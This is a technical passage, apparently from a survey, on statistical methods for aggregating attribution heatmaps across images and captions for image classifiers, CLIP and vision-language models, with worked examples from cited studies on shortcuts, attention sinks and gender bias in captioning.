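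The correction can be large in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for the accuracy of language models on tests with related questions. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. On RACE-H, with about three questions per passage, it was only 1.10 times as large. Accuracy is not an attribution, but the same reasoning applies to any score that an analyst averages over inputs. Miller's formula also works when the groups differ in size. Let SE be the uncorrected standard error, and let dᵢ be the score of question i minus the overall average. The corrected standard error is then

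$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs } \{i,j\} \text{ in the same group}} d_i\, d_j}$$

The sum is large when scores for questions in the same group tend to lie on the same side of the average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares Miller's formula with a regression that gives each group its own random offset. The two methods agree if questions are equally correlated within every group. If the correlations differ, Miller's formula uses them as they appear in the data, while the regression applies one pooled value to every group.

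The error of many summaries, such as the share of inputs where a region ranks first among dozens, is easier to estimate with a bootstrap. The analyst draws many new samples from the existing one, with replacement, and measures how much the summary varies across them. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, draws whole groups of items instead of single items. For a vision-language model, the analyst would draw images and keep all the questions about each one. Drawing the questions separately would treat them as independent and understate the error.

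All of these methods need a reasonable number of images, however many questions there are. *GYROval* cites a customary minimum of about 50 groups, because standard errors tend to be too small below that. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual intervals for samples of fewer than a few hundred data points.

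Repeated runs of the same attribution also form a group. Sampling methods such as KernelSHAP give slightly different scores on each run, and an analyst might compute five attributions per input to reduce this noise. The sample size is still the number of inputs, so the analyst should average the five runs for each input and then calculate the standard error across inputs, as Miller recommends for repeated answers to a question. For mean absolute values, the analyst should average the signed scores over the runs before taking absolute values, because averaging absolute values over the runs does not reduce the upward bias that noise produces.

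Comparing two models on the same inputs makes better use of a small sample. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, two separate samples of 1,500 independent inputs give the difference between the models' averages a standard error of 0.44 points. When both models are run on the same 1,500 inputs, the analyst can subtract one model's score from the other's for each input and average the differences. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the standard error to 0.31 points, as much as doubling both separate samples would.

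## Combining heatmaps from different images

The simplest way to combine n heatmaps is to average them position by position, even though the same position can show different things in different photographs:

$$\bar{A}_{x,y} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{(i)}_{x,y}$$

Here the score of pixel (x, y) in image i is the value of A⁽ⁱ⁾ at that position. The average is meaningful if each position shows roughly the same thing in every image. Chest X-rays come close, because patients stand or lie in a standard pose. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise which of three hospital systems had produced an X-ray. It was right for 99.95% of the X-rays from one of them, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A pneumonia detector can do well on the combined data by recognising the hospital,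 because 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the NIH.

To find which locations revealed the hospital, Zech and colleagues divided each X-ray into a 7 × 7 grid, computed the probability of "NIH" for each cell, and averaged over 100 NIH X-rays. They had already removed side views, which would have disrupted the alignment. The coarse grid also helps because each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so a feature often stays in the same cell despite a small difference in pose. The influential features they name include the markers that radiographers add to show left and right.

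Ordinary photographs are not aligned in this way. For example, the picture agency's watermark scores 0.9 in the 10% of bus photographs that carry it. If it falls equally often in each of the four corners, it adds only 0.9 × 0.1 / 4 = 0.0225 to each corner of the mean map.

### Centre bias and attention sinks

Averaging the heatmaps of different photographs mostly shows where photographers put their subjects. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) give the example of ships in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. A classifier may recognise one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails or bow, but the average heatmap is just a bright area in the centre of the image.

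Researchers who study human gaze have long known this pattern. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes a central peak in the average of where people look across many images, partly because photographers centre the main subject and partly because viewers tend to look at the middle anyway. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) suggests that the photographers may be the main reason. *On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images* (2015) cites an earlier definition by which a salient object most probably lies near the centre. These findings are about people, but the photographers' habit affects models too. If a model relies on the main subject, whatever that is, its mean heatmap will be bright in the middle. A model that relies on the bus and one that relies on the road just beneath it could have almost the same mean heatmap.

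Heatmaps made from attention weights have another problem. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that text generators such as LLaVA-1.5 give high attention weights to some image patches that are unrelated to the word being processed. These patches, which they call visual attention sinks, are the same within one photograph whether the word is "knife" or "cup". Their vectors have extremely large values in a few fixed dimensions (1415 and 2533 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). The beginning-of-text token has large values in the same dimensions, and language models are known to give it a lot of attention although it carries little meaning.

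Kang and colleagues found that stopping the text tokens from reading the sink patches barely changed the model's performance, while blocking the same number of random patches reduced it considerably. Averaging attention maps over many questions about one photograph would therefore highlight patches that the model hardly uses, and adding questions would only make the pattern look more reliable.

The effect of sinks on an average over different photographs is less clear. In Pascal VOC images, sinks lie in the background 90.5% of the time, but so do 82.9% of all patches. In MS-COCO, the figures are 93.7% and 90.5%. The evidence that sinks stay in fixed positions comes from comparing words within one photograph, so sinks may well move between photographs and add diffuse brightness to the background of the mean map.

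In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025) gave the text generator InstructBLIP a completely black image and asked it for a description. Fewer than 10% of the image tokens received more than 50% of the relevance, and the pattern was similar for other meaningless images and questions. They traced each token's influence through all the layers instead of reading the attention weights of a single layer, so the skew is not limited to raw attention weights. However, a module called a Q-Former condenses the image into a small set of tokens, each of which can draw on the whole picture rather than a single patch. The result therefore shows that some tokens dominate regardless of content, but not that some places in the image do.

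A preference for certain positions can also be real model behaviour. In *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025) placed pairs of images side by side and found that models described the left one first in about 97% of cases under neutral prompts. A model fine-tuned on Arabic, which is read from right to left, had the same bias. A mean heatmap that is brighter on the left could therefore be accurate for the opening words of such descriptions. The analyst can check by swapping the two images. If the brightness stays on the left, it depends on position rather than content.

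### Comparing a mean map with a control

A bright area in a mean heatmap is evidence for a claim only if it would be dimmer when the claim does not apply. To test a claim about colour questions, the analyst can compute a second mean map for unrelated questions about the same photographs. Suppose a central patch averages 0.30 over colour questions and 0.27 over questions about the weather. Only the difference of 0.03 could support the claim. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* recommends evaluating predictions of human gaze in a similar way, by measuring how much better they do than a map of the centre bias.

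This control removes most of the effect of attention sinks, since they are the same for both kinds of question, but it does not solve the alignment problem. Colour questions tend to name an object, which is usually near the centre, while weather questions concern the sky, usually at the top. The difference between the two maps would therefore be positive in the centre, so it would not show whether the model used the bus or the road.

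Another control is a model with random weights. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier work found some attribution methods fail to reveal the differences between trained and untrained models, even when their scores add up correctly. If the mean map of a randomised model has the same bright centre, the centre comes from the images or the attribution method, not from what the model learned.

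The analyst can also use a meaningless image, such as a black one, as the control. Fazli and colleagues record the attention weights for such an image and a question like "What is this?", then rescale the weights for real images by the inverse of these reference weights. They do this so that the model describes fewer objects that are not there, but an analyst could correct a heatmap in the same way. A patch with a weight of 0.40 on both the real and the black image has a ratio of 1, while a patch with 0.10 on the real image and 0.02 on the black one has a ratio of 5 and stands out. However, dividing can also produce large ratios from tiny weights. A patch with weights of 0.002 and 0.0002 has a ratio of 10, which could easily be noise. Fazli and colleagues weaken the correction by mixing the original and rescaled weights.

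### Clustering whole heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts explanations into groups as GAM does, but compares whole heatmaps instead of scores for named features. It works in four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output score back through the model layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs of each unit in proportion to their contributions, so that the pixel scores add up to the output.
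2. Shrink all heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps in a network and looks for groups with many links inside and few between them.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues of that network. A large gap indicates well-separated groups, which a person then inspects.

They applied SpRAy to a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier, trained on the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs. For "horse", it found four groups of heatmaps. One highlighted a horse and rider, and another hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two highlighted a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. About one fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Cutting it out weakened the "horse" prediction considerably, and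 pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on a neural network tested on the same horse photographs.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag by looking at individual heatmaps. More impressively, SpRAy revealed that the neural network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding that the researchers had added at the borders to make each image square. Manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

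Comparing heatmaps by position works well for padding, which is always at the border. It works less well for the source tag, which SpRAy split into two groups according to the shape of the photograph. Hinns and Martens argue that a watermark whose position varies would produce a separate group for each position. If a watermark appeared in 20% of photographs, spread evenly over four corners, each group would contain only 5% of the photographs, and the analyst would have to notice that all four groups show the same watermark.

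### Averaging one known region

If the analyst already suspects a cue, a segmentation model can find it in every image, wherever it is. Pfau and colleagues did this for the ink that doctors draw on skin to mark the site of a biopsy. They had 12,563 photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes, and a segmentation network that marked the inked pixels. For a heatmap A and a set M of inked pixels, the score of one image is the mean over those pixels:

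$$m = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,y)\in M} A_{x,y}$$

Averaging m over the images gives what Pfau and colleagues call global saliency. This requires the images' scores to be on a comparable scale. If the pixel scores of each image add up to the model's confidence, the total over the ink pixels is the ink's share of that confidence. Otherwise, they suggest rescaling the heatmaps or counting what fraction of the highest-scoring pixels lie on ink. Even heatmaps that add up to the confidence turned out to need rescaling for each model. Two of their models had clearly different distributions of scores, although their confidence levels did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

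Pfau and colleagues compared models trained on different sets of photographs. In the original set, the share of photographs with ink ranged from 48% for moles to 76% for actinic keratosis, a kind of sun damage. In a balanced set, it was 66% for every class, so ink gave no information about the diagnosis. Balancing reduced the variance of the ink score between classes from 0.007 to 0.003, but with only seven classes the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.33). The original model's ink score was consistently high for melanoma, although only 58% of melanoma photographs had ink. Pfau and colleagues suspect, but had not tested, that ink resembles dark skin pigment.

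As Pfau and colleagues included photographs with higher ink scores, the model's accuracy rose for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth (a rank correlation of 0.81), and fell for the other classes (−0.89). This would be expected if the model treated ink as evidence for those two diagnoses. The correlations are probably inflated, because each group of photographs contained all the previous ones. An experiment with edited photographs gives firmer support. When the researchers blanked out everything except the ink, the original model kept its diagnosis for 52% of photographs, whereas the balanced model changed its answer to "Other" for 79%.

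Dividing by the number of pixels makes m a measure of density, which favours small regions. Suppose a source tag covers 500 pixels with a mean score of 0.01, and a horse covers 20,000 pixels with a mean score of 0.002. The tag has the higher mean, but its total is only 5, while the horse's is 40. An analyst who wants to know how much of the output each region accounts for should compare the totals.

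### Segment Attribution Tables

Global saliency covers one region that the analyst has picked in advance. Hinns and Martens extend it to many named regions at once in what they call Segment Attribution Tables, the source of the relative and absolute averages introduced above. The procedure for one image is as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap with any attribution method.
2. Run a segmentation model that returns a name and a mask for each segment, such as "mane" or "eyes". Masks may overlap.
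3. Average the heatmap over each mask, using the formula for m.
4. Take the absolute value of each average, so that scores of opposite sign within a segment cancel first.
5. Rank the segments, with rank 1 for the highest value.

The table also records each segment's size, position and total score, so the analyst can check whether a small segment ranks highly only because of its density.

The next step is to combine the tables of N images. Let n_k be the number of images in which the segmentation model found segment k, and let a_{k,i} be the segment's absolute mean score in image i. The relative mean R_k and the absolute mean B_k, which counts a missing segment as zero, are then:

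$$R_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,:\,k \text{ found}} a_{k,i}, \qquad B_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,k \text{ found}} a_{k,i} = \frac{n_k}{N}\,R_k$$

The two averages can put segments in opposite orders. Take the relative means that Hinns and Martens found for watermarked zebras, 0.0135 for the watermark and 0.0051 for the mane. Suppose that the watermark appeared in 20 of 100 images and the mane in 90 (these frequencies are invented):

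| Segment | Images with the segment | Relative mean | Absolute mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark | 20 | 0.0135 | 0.0027 |
| Mane | 90 | 0.0051 | 0.0046 |

The watermark ranks first by relative mean, and the mane ranks first by absolute mean. The watermark would need to appear in 34 images to match the mane's absolute mean. Both rankings are valid. An auditor looking for shortcuts would want the relative mean, while the absolute mean describes the whole collection.

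The absolute mean also depends on segmentation quality, because a mane that the segmentation model misses counts as zero. If the model found only 50 of the 90 manes, the absolute mean would fall to about 0.0026 and the watermark would rank first again, even though the classifier had not changed.

Besides the 100 chihuahua photographs described above, Hinns and Martens tested the same image classifier on 100 photographs each of fire engines and zebras, all from the ImageNet collection. ChatGPT proposed twelve segment names for each class, which the researchers edited. They discarded mislabelled and ambiguous photographs, so their results describe clear examples of each class. They also widened each mask by two pixels because the heatmaps tended to be brightest at the edges of segments.

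Their next test used a dataset of six actions in which the training photographs pair each action with a setting, such as climbing with rock walls and diving with water. They trained one network on these photographs and another on a mixture that included actions in other settings. In all three classes they show (climbing, diving and fishing), the person scored higher in the second network than in the first, and parts of the setting, such as rock, water and sea, generally scored lower. Still, the person had the highest score in only one of the six tables. The second network's training also included random cropping and flipping, so the wider range of settings may not explain the whole difference.

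The watermark test was more controlled. Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs, and varied the share of zebras that had one. They then compared each network's accuracy on clean and on watermarked test photographs:

| Watermarked zebras in training | Watermark in the tables | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From about 15% | Clearly influential | Relatively stable |
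| 25% | Mean rank about 2.3 | Differs by 3.6 points between clean and watermarked photographs |
| Highest shares | Mean rank about 1.5 | Differs by up to 50 points |

A difference of 50 points means that the network classified every watermarked photograph as a zebra and every clean one as a horse. The tables therefore showed the shortcut while accuracy was still barely changing. This is plausible, because a network that has learned both the watermark and the zebra's eyes can score well with or without the watermark. The test photographs were the same for every network, so the watermark's rising rank must come from the training and not from its size or colour.

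However, the test was easier than an audit would be. Every test photograph had a watermark, even when only 15% of the training photographs of zebras did. The test therefore covered a cue that was rare in training, but did not show how the method handles one that is rare in the photographs being examined. If only 15 of 100 test photographs had a watermark, the watermark's relative mean would be an average of only 15 scores, and its absolute mean would fall by 85%. Hinns and Martens also gave the segmentation model the name "watermark", which replaced "neck", the least influential of their twelve segments for zebras. Without that name, the watermark's score would have gone to whatever segment it overlapped, or to none. The test shows that the method can measure a suspected cue, but not that it would find an unknown one. An analyst can reduce this problem by adding a segment for all the pixels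 that no mask covers. A high score for that segment would be a reason to look at those photographs.

### When a question or caption accompanies the image

The experiments with SpRAy, global saliency and Segment Attribution Tables all used image classifiers, where every heatmap in a class can explain the same output, such as the score for "zebra". A vision-language model's heatmap also depends on the text, so the same photograph has a different map for each question or caption. The maps may also explain different outputs, such as "red" for one and "two" for the next.

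Segment names are also no longer enough to align the heatmaps. Suppose the bus scores 0.60 in 50 photographs with a question about the bus and 0.05 in 50 photographs with a question about the weather. The mean for "bus" is 0.325, which describes neither kind of question. Naming segments by their role in the text is more useful, with names such as "object the question names", "other object" and "background". The object the question names then has a mean of 0.60, and the analyst can combine its scores with those of the man in "Is the man wearing a hat?" The segmentation model can take its segment names from the nouns in the question, but it may wrongly mark part of the image if the question mentions an object that isn't in it.

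Long answers make it harder to decide how much weight to give each word's heatmap. Fazli and colleagues found that the image's share of the relevance declined as InstructBLIP's descriptions grew longer, so if an analyst adds up the raw heatmaps for all the words of an answer, the early words will tend to dominate. Scaling each map to the same total before adding would fix this, but a word that hardly depends on the image would then have as much influence as one that names an object in it.

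One can also score each heatmap against a reference for the same image and average only the scores, which avoids alignment. Xu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) do this in *MedExplainer* for vision-language models that read medical images. They pair each image with a written description of a disease and use the model to compute the probability that the two match. They then hide 30% of the image's regions at a time to find the m regions that affect this probability most. The score for each image is the fraction of these m regions that experts also marked as important. To combine the scores, they discard the highest and lowest, for example 10% at each end, and average the rest.

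The result, which Xu and colleagues call a global explanation, measures agreement with experts and does not identify which features the model uses. Discarding the extremes can also hide the cases that matter most. If the agreement is 0.8 for 92 images and zero for the other 8, the ordinary mean is 0.74. Dropping the ten lowest and ten highest values raises the mean to exactly 0.8 and hides the 8 images in which the model's most influential regions had nothing in common with the experts' choice.

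## Aggregating over captions

Unlike a one-word answer, a caption such as "A red bus passes a white van" can have a heatmap for each word, for a phrase such as "a red bus" or for the whole caption. The analyst has to choose the unit before averaging, because each unit supports a different claim. Maps for "van" over many captions can show whether the model relies on vans when it writes that word. Maps for whole captions can show which parts of a picture affect its description, but a bright van in such a map could get its score from "white", "passes" or "van".

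### From word maps to a response map

GLIMPSE, Shen's method, combines the word maps of one response in a weighted average. For word t (strictly, token t), let Rₜ be its heatmap, pₜ the probability the model gave it, and aₜ the average relevance of the prompt's tokens to it. The combined map is

$$\tilde{R} = \sum_t \beta_t R_t, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{p_t\, a_t}{\sum_k p_k\, a_k}$$

Suppose a model describes a table of food, and "rice" has p = 0.9 and a = 0.5, while "noodles" has p = 0.3 and a = 0.3. The products are 0.45 and 0.09, so "rice" gets 83% of the weight and "noodles" 17%. In one of Shen's examples, the model mentioned noodles that were not in the picture, and the word's low probability reduced its influence on the combined map. This helps if the map is meant to summarise a response, but an auditor who wants to know why a model invents objects would lose the most relevant evidence.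 On a set of questions with human attention maps, removing both weights lowered the rank correlation between GLIMPSE's maps and the human ones from 0.250 to 0.182.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, let the analyst select any set T of words to explain. Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into a set V of regions and looks for a small subset S that is both sufficient and necessary for those words. With pₜ(S) as the probability of word t when only the regions in S are visible, and the prompt and earlier words unchanged, EAGLE tries to maximise

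$$F(S) = \sum_{t \in T} \Big[\,p_t(S) + 1 - p_t(V \setminus S)\Big]$$

If "bus" has a probability of 0.8 when only the bus is visible and 0.1 when everything except the bus is visible, the bus region scores 0.8 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.7. A word that does not depend on the image has the same probability in both cases, so it adds 1 for every S and cannot affect the result. EAGLE therefore needs no separate weights for words like "a" and "of".

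EAGLE adds one region at a time, always the one that raises F most. With 64 regions, it evaluates 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 candidate sets. Chen and colleagues report about 283 seconds for a word-level explanation of LLaVA-1.5, so a sample of 1,500 words would take about 118 hours at that speed. An analyst with limited computing time may have to choose between better maps and a larger sample.

As with GLIMPSE, EAGLE's result remains a local explanation even when it covers every word. In *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors*, Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2023) nevertheless call an explanation of a whole caption "global". They mask parts of the image, let the model write a new caption each time, and compute Shapley values from the distance between the embeddings of the new and original captions. They argue that a caption's meaning depends on how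 its words combine, which separate maps for each word do not show. This is a good reason to explain whole captions, but each explanation still covers only one image.

Word maps from the same caption are also not independent observations. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, found that the map for a word can share patterns with the maps for earlier words. They studied maps that score each image token by how strongly its internal vector points to the word in question. To correct such a map A, they build a weighted average C of the maps for the preceding words and subtract as much of it as fits:

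$$A' = A - \beta C, \qquad \beta = \frac{\langle A, C\rangle}{\langle C, C\rangle}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying two maps position by position and summing the products. Combined with averaging over several resized or padded versions of the image, this raised a measure of overlap with the named objects from 39.10 to 44.45 for one model on COCO captions.

Averaging over more captions would not remove this kind of error, because captions tend to have a regular word order. If most captions with a horse begin "a man riding", the man may appear in many of the maps for "horse", and averaging them would make it look as if the model recognises horses by their riders. Subtracting C is also risky. In "a red bus", both words should depend on the bus, so subtracting the map for "red" could remove correct evidence for "bus".

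### Matching words to regions

The methods so far explain generated words. A dual encoder instead gives the whole caption a single match score, so the analyst has to work out which words matched which regions. Attributing the score to the image alone, or to the text alone, cannot show this. Suppose "bus" matches the bus in the photograph with a strength of 0.4, and "van" matches the van with 0.4. Each region and each word then has a total of 0.4. If the model had confused the two, matching "bus" to the van and "van" to the bus, all four totals would still be 0.4.

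Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, therefore give a score to each pair of a word and an image patch. Let g(a) be the vector for image a and h(b) the vector for caption b, so that the match score is

$$f(a,b) = \sum_k g_k(a)\,h_k(b)$$

The baselines are a black image r and a string of padding tokens q. The first step is to remove what each input contributes without the other:

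$$\Delta = f(a,b) - f(r,b) - f(a,q) + f(r,q)$$

If the four scores are 0.30, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.06, Δ is 0.14. Subtracting both single-baseline scores removes f(r, q) twice, so the last term adds it back once.

The second step uses the fact that the image vector does not depend on the caption, nor the caption vector on the image. Inserting the formula for f lets the four terms factorise:

$$\Delta = \sum_k \big[g_k(a) - g_k(r)\big]\,\big[h_k(b) - h_k(q)\big]$$

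(Moeller and colleagues write Δ as a double integral and separate it into two, which comes to the same thing.)

Each bracket is now a change from a baseline to a real input, which integrated gradients can divide among the input's parts. For the image,

$$g_k(a) - g_k(r) = \sum_i (a_i - r_i)\,J_{ki}, \qquad J_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k\big(r + \alpha(a - r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A Jacobian is the table of gradients of every output with respect to every input, and J is its average along the straight line from r to a. Moeller and colleagues call it an integrated Jacobian and approximate it with 50 steps. The caption has a corresponding table K. Multiplying the two brackets gives a score for every pair of an image feature i and a text feature j:

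$$A_{ij} = (a_i - r_i)\Big(\sum_k J_{ki}\,K_{kj}\Big)(b_j - q_j)$$

These scores add up to Δ, apart from the error of the 50-step approximation. They add up to the match score only if all three baseline scores are close to zero. In the example above, they would add up to 0.14, while the match score is 0.30.

Each patch and token consists of many features, so the last step is to sum the scores for each patch-token pair. An image with about 200 patches and a caption with about 10 tokens give about 2,000 scores. Summing these over the tokens in "a red bus" produces a heatmap for that phrase, and summing them over the patches inside a box around the bus produces a score for each word. Summing over both gives one number for how strongly the phrase matched the box, which an analyst can average over many captions.

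The factorisation works only if the two encoders are separate, so the method does not apply to text generators such as LLaVA or to models like LXMERT that combine image and text in one network. Moeller and colleagues start from the features in the second-to-last layer rather than from pixels. By that layer, each patch's features include information from other patches, so a high score at one position may partly reflect something elsewhere in the image.

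### Point game energy

To combine the maps for thousands of phrases, Moeller and colleagues compare each map with a box that people drew around the named object. Point game energy is the share of the positive attribution that falls inside the box B:

$$\text{PGE} = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} \max(A_i, 0)}{\sum_i \max(A_i, 0)}$$

Here Aᵢ is the score of patch i for the phrase. The older pointing game records only whether the highest-scoring patch lies in the box. Both measures avoid the alignment problem of averaging heatmaps because the box follows the object's position in each image.

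About 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO gave these results, all in percent:

| Model | Median energy | Highest patch in the box | Pairs with energy above 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 72.3 | 79.0 | 35.7 |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 49.4 | 63.3 | 22.0 |
| The LAION model after tuning | 71.1 | 83.2 | 47.3 |

LAION is a public collection of images and texts from the web. The tuning continued CLIP's ordinary training on COCO captions, without any boxes. It raised the median almost to the level of OpenAI's model, but the tuned model has many more pairs with an energy above 80 than OpenAI's does, a difference the median does not show.

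The gain from tuning suggests that the original LAION model had not fully learned which words in COCO captions go with which objects. The test pairs are the same before and after tuning, so the gain comes from a change in the model rather than in the photographs.

Averages for single object classes, which are semi-global explanations, vary widely. In the untuned LAION model, mean energy ranged from 0.92 for sheep (standard deviation 0.08) to 0.07 for snowboards (standard deviation 0.07). Cell phones and baseball bats were also near the bottom. Tuning improved most classes, and the largest gains relative to the spread of scores were for horses, benches, giraffes, aeroplanes and clocks.

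Another test used photographs with two named objects of different classes. The total attribution between a phrase and its own object's box was positive in 97.1% of cases. The total between the phrase and the other object's box was negative in 65.6% of cases, meaning that the wrong object counted as evidence against a match. After tuning, this share rose to 70.1%.

Moeller and colleagues then sorted the failures by hand, taking about 200 pairs with an energy below 0.2 from each of three models. In about half of them, the object appeared in a scene with things that usually accompany it, such as a baseball field, a bathroom or an office. The other failures included hidden objects, unusual scenes, real misidentifications and maps that spread slightly beyond the box. (Deciding how much credit each of several co-occurring objects deserves is difficult for any attribution.)

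They also changed captions by replacing one object with a plausible but wrong one. In a small set of COCO captions edited by hand, the match score fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the attribution between the changed word and the original object's box. In captions generated from a template, the score fell in 89.1% of cases and the attribution in 74.1%. This supports the box results because it shows that the attributions usually respond when the word no longer fits the object.

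### The size of the box

A map with the same score everywhere has an energy equal to the box's share of the image. A sheep that fills half the photograph would therefore score 0.5 even if the map contained no information, whereas a snowboard that fills 5% would score 0.05. Moeller and colleagues do not correct the energies for this, so some of the gap between sheep and snowboards may simply reflect size. One possible correction is

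$$\frac{\text{PGE} - u}{1 - u}$$

where u is the box's share of the image. It gives 0 for a uniform map and 1 for a map entirely inside the box. Suppose a dining table fills 60% of a photograph and has an energy of 0.70, while a clock fills 5% and has an energy of 0.50. The table scores higher before the correction, but afterwards it has 0.25 and the clock 0.47.

Object size can also affect the analysis of failures. A diffuse map can easily have an energy below 0.2 if the box is small, but not if the box covers half the image. The 200 failures per model therefore probably include too many small objects, and the share of failures in correlated scenes might differ for large objects.

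Box size is less of a concern in the comparisons between models, since every model has the same boxes. It is also less of a concern in the test with two objects, where each box serves once as the right object and once as the wrong one. If size were responsible for the positive totals, it would raise the totals for right and wrong objects equally.

There is also some evidence that the overall median of 72.3 is far above what box size alone would produce. Moeller and colleagues compared their method with InteractionLIME, an extension of LIME that fits a simple model of word-patch pairs to randomly masked inputs. For OpenAI's CLIP, hiding patches in the order of InteractionLIME's scores lowered the match score hardly any faster than hiding them at random, so its maps seem nearly uninformative. Their median energy was 27.9.

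A simplified version of the second-order method, with a single integration step and zeros as baselines, had a median of only 38.6 for the same model and captions. An analyst using that version might have concluded that CLIP rarely matches words to the right objects.

The rules for selecting pairs narrow the claim further. An object counted only if the photograph contained a single instance of its class, the caption named it and its box was larger than one patch, which is about 0.5% of an image with 200 patches. Each rule removes some harder or more ambiguous cases:

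- The rule of a single instance excludes flocks and crowds, so the sheep in the test may be larger than sheep in COCO generally. It also excludes every object that a caption mentions but the photograph lacks.
- The rule that the caption names the object excludes things that people find too minor to mention.
- The minimum size excludes the smallest objects, which a model may well find the hardest.

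The test does not cover verbs, colours or words such as "behind", because they have no boxes. The median of 72.3 supports the claim that OpenAI's CLIP usually matches the names of single, visible objects to roughly the right place, but not the much broader claim that it understands captions in general.

### The words "man" and "woman"

Auditors may care more about whether a word depends on something it should not. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) asked whether captioning models write "man" or "woman" because of the person in the picture or the setting. Their training images had about three men for every woman, and models often exaggerate such imbalances. Their standard model, which combined an image classifier with a recurrent network for text, used a male word for 34.1% of the images of women and a female word for 4.2% of the images of men. The gender labels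 came from human-written captions, so they describe how a person looked to an annotator, not how that person identified.

Burns and colleagues computed maps for the words "man" and "woman" on 500 images of each and counted how often the highest point fell on the person. Every model received the same human-written captions. This is a useful control, because otherwise each model would be tested on the words it chose to write, and a model that wrote "person" in difficult cases would have an easier test. They used two kinds of map: occlusion and Grad-CAM, which combines the features of a late layer with their gradients. The results for "man" were:

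| Map | Random point | Standard model | Equalizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 19.5% | 34.3% | 45.2% |
| Occlusion | 17.5% | 40.4% | 51.1% |

The random point serves as a baseline, which the energies for CLIP lack. It lands on the person in just under a fifth of the images, roughly the share of the image that the person covers. The standard model did about twice as well, but its heatmap still peaked elsewhere in most images. A peak outside the person in 60% or more of 500 images is harder to dismiss as an accident than a single heatmap that peaks on a snowboard.

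Burns and colleagues trained a model called Equalizer to reduce this problem. The training penalised any preference between "man" and "woman" when a mask covered the person, and rewarded a confident choice when the person was visible. On the balanced set of 1,000 images, Equalizer's error rate was 8.1%, compared with 19.3% for the standard model.

They also used the maps to find what the models relied on instead. For each type of object, they divided the number of images in which the map peaked on it by the number of images that contained it. Umbrellas, benches and suitcases had higher rates for women, and trucks, couches and pizza had higher rates for men. The average difference between the sexes was 0.12 for the standard model and 0.08 for Equalizer. This breakdown is more useful to an auditor than the overall hit rate because an auditor can use it to pick particular cues to test.

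The hit rate uses only the highest point in each map, so it does not reflect how the rest of the attribution is distributed. If the person gets 60% of the attribution spread over a large area and a snowboard gets 10% in one small spot, the highest point may fall on the snowboard, and the image would count as a miss. The person's energy score would still be 0.6. A high hit rate also does not rule out bias, since the model might rely on clothing, which Burns and colleagues note may be inappropriate in some applications.

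A more direct check is to cover the person, which removes the visible evidence of gender. Equalizer should then write male and female words equally often, but it wrote male words 1.98 times as often as female ones. The ratio was 3.45 for a version trained without the penalty for preferring one gender when the person is masked. So the setting still influenced Equalizer's choice of words, although the outline of the mask may have revealed something about the person's build.

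These models are old, and their hit rates say little about later text generators. Chen and colleagues ran a pointing game on object words in captions by LLaVA-1.5 and other generators, but did not examine gender. For LLaVA-1.5, the highest point fell on the object's exact outline this often:

| Attribution method | Highest point on the object |
| --- | --- |
| EAGLE | 77.9% |
| IGOS++ | 55.8% |
| TAM | 14.3% |
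| LLaVA-CAM | 11.7% |

IGOS++ uses gradients to search for an informative mask, TAM uses internal activations, and LLaVA-CAM uses gradients. The model is the same in every row, so the differences come from the methods. An auditor who used only LLaVA-CAM might report that LLaVA-1.5 hardly relies on the objects it names. The test also probably covered only 77 words, since all the hit rates Chen and colleagues give for LLaVA-1.5 match fractions of 77. If so, EAGLE's 77.9% would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points, which is narrow enough to put it above IGOS++ but too wide for fine comparisons between models.

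### A dictionary of concepts for one word

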